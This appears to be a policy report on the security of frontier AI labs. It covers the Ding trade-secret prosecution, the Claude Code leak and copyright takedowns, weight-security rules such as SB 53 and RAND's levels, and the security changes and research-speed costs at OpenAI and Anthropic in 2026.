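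Ding meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could copy and improve on Google's system. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google locked him out in late 2023, after it learned that he had publicly presented his startup to investors.

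At trial the two sides disagreed about how useful the files were. Prosecutors said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google a decade. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, said that competitors would find some of the information valuable but could not use it to copy Google's data centre technology, as Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. Both could be right, because the files might have saved a capable company years of work and still been useless to a startup without chips or factories.

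The defence also argued that Google had not protected its secrets. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, the confidentiality labels were inconsistent, and some of the technology was already in Google's patents. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers later claimed that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). But the theft convictions stood, so a lab can probably give most of its engineers access to a monorepo without losing legal protection for the code in it.

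In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven economic espionage convictions because the prosecution had not shown, as the law requires, that when Ding copied the files he meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. The evidence of his plans with Chinese state bodies came from months later. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The decision makes it harder to use the espionage law against an insider who copies files first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

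On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They said that Zhisuan no longer existed, that no technology company would trust him again and that he might have to leave the United States.

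Ding's prosecution therefore ended his career and perhaps discouraged others. It probably did less to prevent misuse of the files, because Google had already locked him out, and his lawyers maintain that he never used, passed on or tried to sell them. But he had finished copying them more than six months before Google acted. In that time, a buyer with its own chips could have read everything, and a court could not have undone what the buyer's engineers had learned.

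The sentence may not deter someone whom a rival has offered a fortune. It was shorter than the 18 months that Anthony Levandowski received in 2020 for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge in that case called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any time.

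US courts have even less power over a foreign company that obtains the material. In 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of stealing designs from the American company Micron. Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case* notes that the Justice Department has won many convictions of individuals but rarely prosecuted Chinese companies. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the department dropped an espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, after 15 years. A training method would lose nearly all its value in far less time.

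Trade restrictions can work faster. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Fujian Jinhua in 2018, when the company's $6 billion plant was within months of full production. Blacklisting limits what American suppliers may sell to a company. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so blacklisting a Chinese AI company would add less to the existing limits.

### Why takedowns could not recall Claude Code

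After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic relied on copyright instead of trade secret law. A copyright owner can send a notice to a website such as GitHub, which usually removes the copied files to avoid liability. The process is quick, needs no judge, and works reasonably well against identical copies on large American sites. It can't remove copies from someone's laptop or from a host that ignores the notices.

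Copyright also protects the way a program is written, but not its ideas or methods. A line-by-line translation of the leaked files into Rust would probably infringe, just as an unauthorised translation of a novel would, but a new program that does the same things in its own way normally would not. The versions of Claude Code that people made by using AI tools to rewrite it in other languages may or may not infringe, and Anthropic would have to compare each one with the original to tell. Its claim may be weaker for any parts that Claude wrote with little human input, because US copyright requires a human author.

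Even a takedown that removed every public copy of the code would protect Anthropic's business more than the public. A competitor that wants to sell a copy has to show it to customers, so Anthropic can find it and object, but a criminal needs only one private copy and has no reason to publish it.

### Commercial loss and misuse risk

A leak can cost a lab a lot of money but hardly help anyone misuse a model. CPO Magazine judged that the Claude Code leak had probably done serious damage to Anthropic, coming before its planned stock market listing and while Claude was gaining popularity. But the files gave criminals little that open-source agent tooling did not already offer.

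The damage may also have been smaller than it looked. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, so the leak did not stop the listing. It could still have reduced the company's sales or share price, but outsiders have no good way to measure either effect.

The first xAI key was the opposite case. It gave strangers a way to use an unreleased model, even though it revealed no design that a competitor could copy and xAI could cancel it without losing much.

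Trade secret law protects information only if it has economic value, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a leak would be. For example, a list of requests that get past a model's safeguards might be worth little to a rival company but be very useful to someone planning an attack.

### What the safety rules cover

California's SB 53, the first US state law on the safety of frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they prevent anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The clause on weights doesn't mention training code or methods, and it sets no minimum level of security. Developers may remove trade secrets from the framework before publishing it. They must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident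 only if it leads to death or injury. Neither Anthropic's publication of Claude Code nor the break-in to OpenAI's monorepo would count under that definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and its security clause is also about unreleased weights.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect their most capable models and the physical infrastructure behind them from theft and unauthorised access, and to state which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. The detailed measures are for protecting weights, and include a register of every place where copies exist, encryption, and limits on the software that can read them. Signatories also commit to general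 network security and regular testing, which would protect a code repository too. The code applies a test of marginal risk by exempting any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights is not a law, but it gave the field a common scale. It pairs each of its five grades of attacker with a security level:

| Level | Whom the lab should be able to stop |
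|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority |

The report's recommendations include keeping weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and preventing people who can send requests to a model from copying it. RAND's researchers thought that labs would need government help to reach level 5. The levels describe the protection of weights, but a lab that can stop a state from stealing its weights will probably protect its code better too.

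Labs' own policies have mostly taken the same approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities, up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security as models pass its thresholds for dangerous abilities. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a similar rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy. That policy called for new protections once a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, or could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company has since rewritten it.

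All three policies base the level of protection on what a model can do. This makes sense for weights but works less well for a training method, which might be dangerous because it could be used to train a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Weights first, or methods too?

The strict focus on weights is easier to justify as protection against misuse than as protection against competitors, because far more thieves could run a stolen model than could use a stolen method. Weights are also easier to guard than methods. A lab can count the weight files, encrypt them and keep them on a few systems, and researchers rarely need to read them. But researchers have to discuss a method with colleagues to improve it.

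Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for guarding methods as carefully as weights is stronger when the thief is a rival company or a state with many chips, because such a thief can use a good method in several new models, while stolen weights gradually become outdated. Before a lab has trained its next model, there are no finished weights to steal, so the code and plans are the most valuable things it has.

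A lab that seriously tries to meet the rules on weights would also have to protect any code that could lead an intruder to them, even where no law mentions that code. The rules would still not cover ordinary training code or research notes.

Weights and the keys that give access to them should come first if the aim is to stop criminals from misusing a model. The rules leave out methods, which is a large gap if the aim is to stop another state from catching up. That gap is understandable because lawmakers in California and New York wrote their rules for catastrophic harm, but compliance with them doesn't show that a lab's methods are secure.

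### What the labs changed in 2026

OpenAI had tightened access in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a policy of "information tenting", under which employees could see or discuss a project only if they had clearance for it. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. Yet in July 2026 a single employee's account was enough to reach the monorepo, so the tenting policy evidently covered only selected projects.

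OpenAI made a bigger change in August 2026, when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. NDTV attributes the figure to one source and reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, leads the effort. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. It also has separate, restricted repositories for sensitive work, which can protect methods as well as weights and so go further than the state laws require.

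On 3 November OpenAI announced another round of security work with Cathedral, the startup that had broken into Anthropic in late October. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws. An exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to a statement reproduced by Mediafax. OpenAI had paid Hacktron $6,500 for a route to its monorepo. The higher rewards give skilled researchers a much better reason to report such a flaw than to sell it.

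Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company used the time to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and replacing some outside software with its own, which would reduce its exposure to compromised tools like LiteLLM.

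Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is evidence of how much AI tools can find, but it doesn't measure how much safer the company is, because it doesn't separate out the issues an intruder could have used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident prompted the delay.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and will know when training starts. The blog adds that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, and said the reason was to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. The prospectus cannot show whether the extra weeks made the weights harder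 to steal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that could help with this. The legislation would require companies to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's and, according to Mathur, to assess security risks before training a model or using it internally. An evaluator could check whether the new clusters exist and who can enter them. But each evaluator is another person with access, so the same limits and monitoring would have to apply to them.

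### The cost in research speed

Security slows research most when it stops colleagues from reading each other's work. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's tents had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and leads to new ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Some former and current employees reached a similar conclusion from how management responded to their warnings. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

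None of these people put a number on the slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay provides one, though part of it was for alignment work. Amodei says that leading American labs are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the gap with China. If a theft would wipe out that lead completely, and the lead is all Anthropic cares about, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of such a theft by about 12 to 23 percentage points.

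That would be a lot to expect from six weeks of work on one model. But the restricted clusters will protect later models too, and a stolen model could do harm unrelated to Anthropic's lead, so a smaller reduction could justify the delay. The calculation also counts the six weeks as entirely lost, although most of the company's other research could continue.

Restricting access to methods will probably hinder research more than restricting access to weights. Researchers can work productively without copying weight files, but they need to know what their colleagues have tried. Labs could reduce this problem by restricting only the newest and most valuable methods and letting staff read the rest. But they would have to decide early which methods to restrict, when even the inventors may not know which ones will work at full scale.
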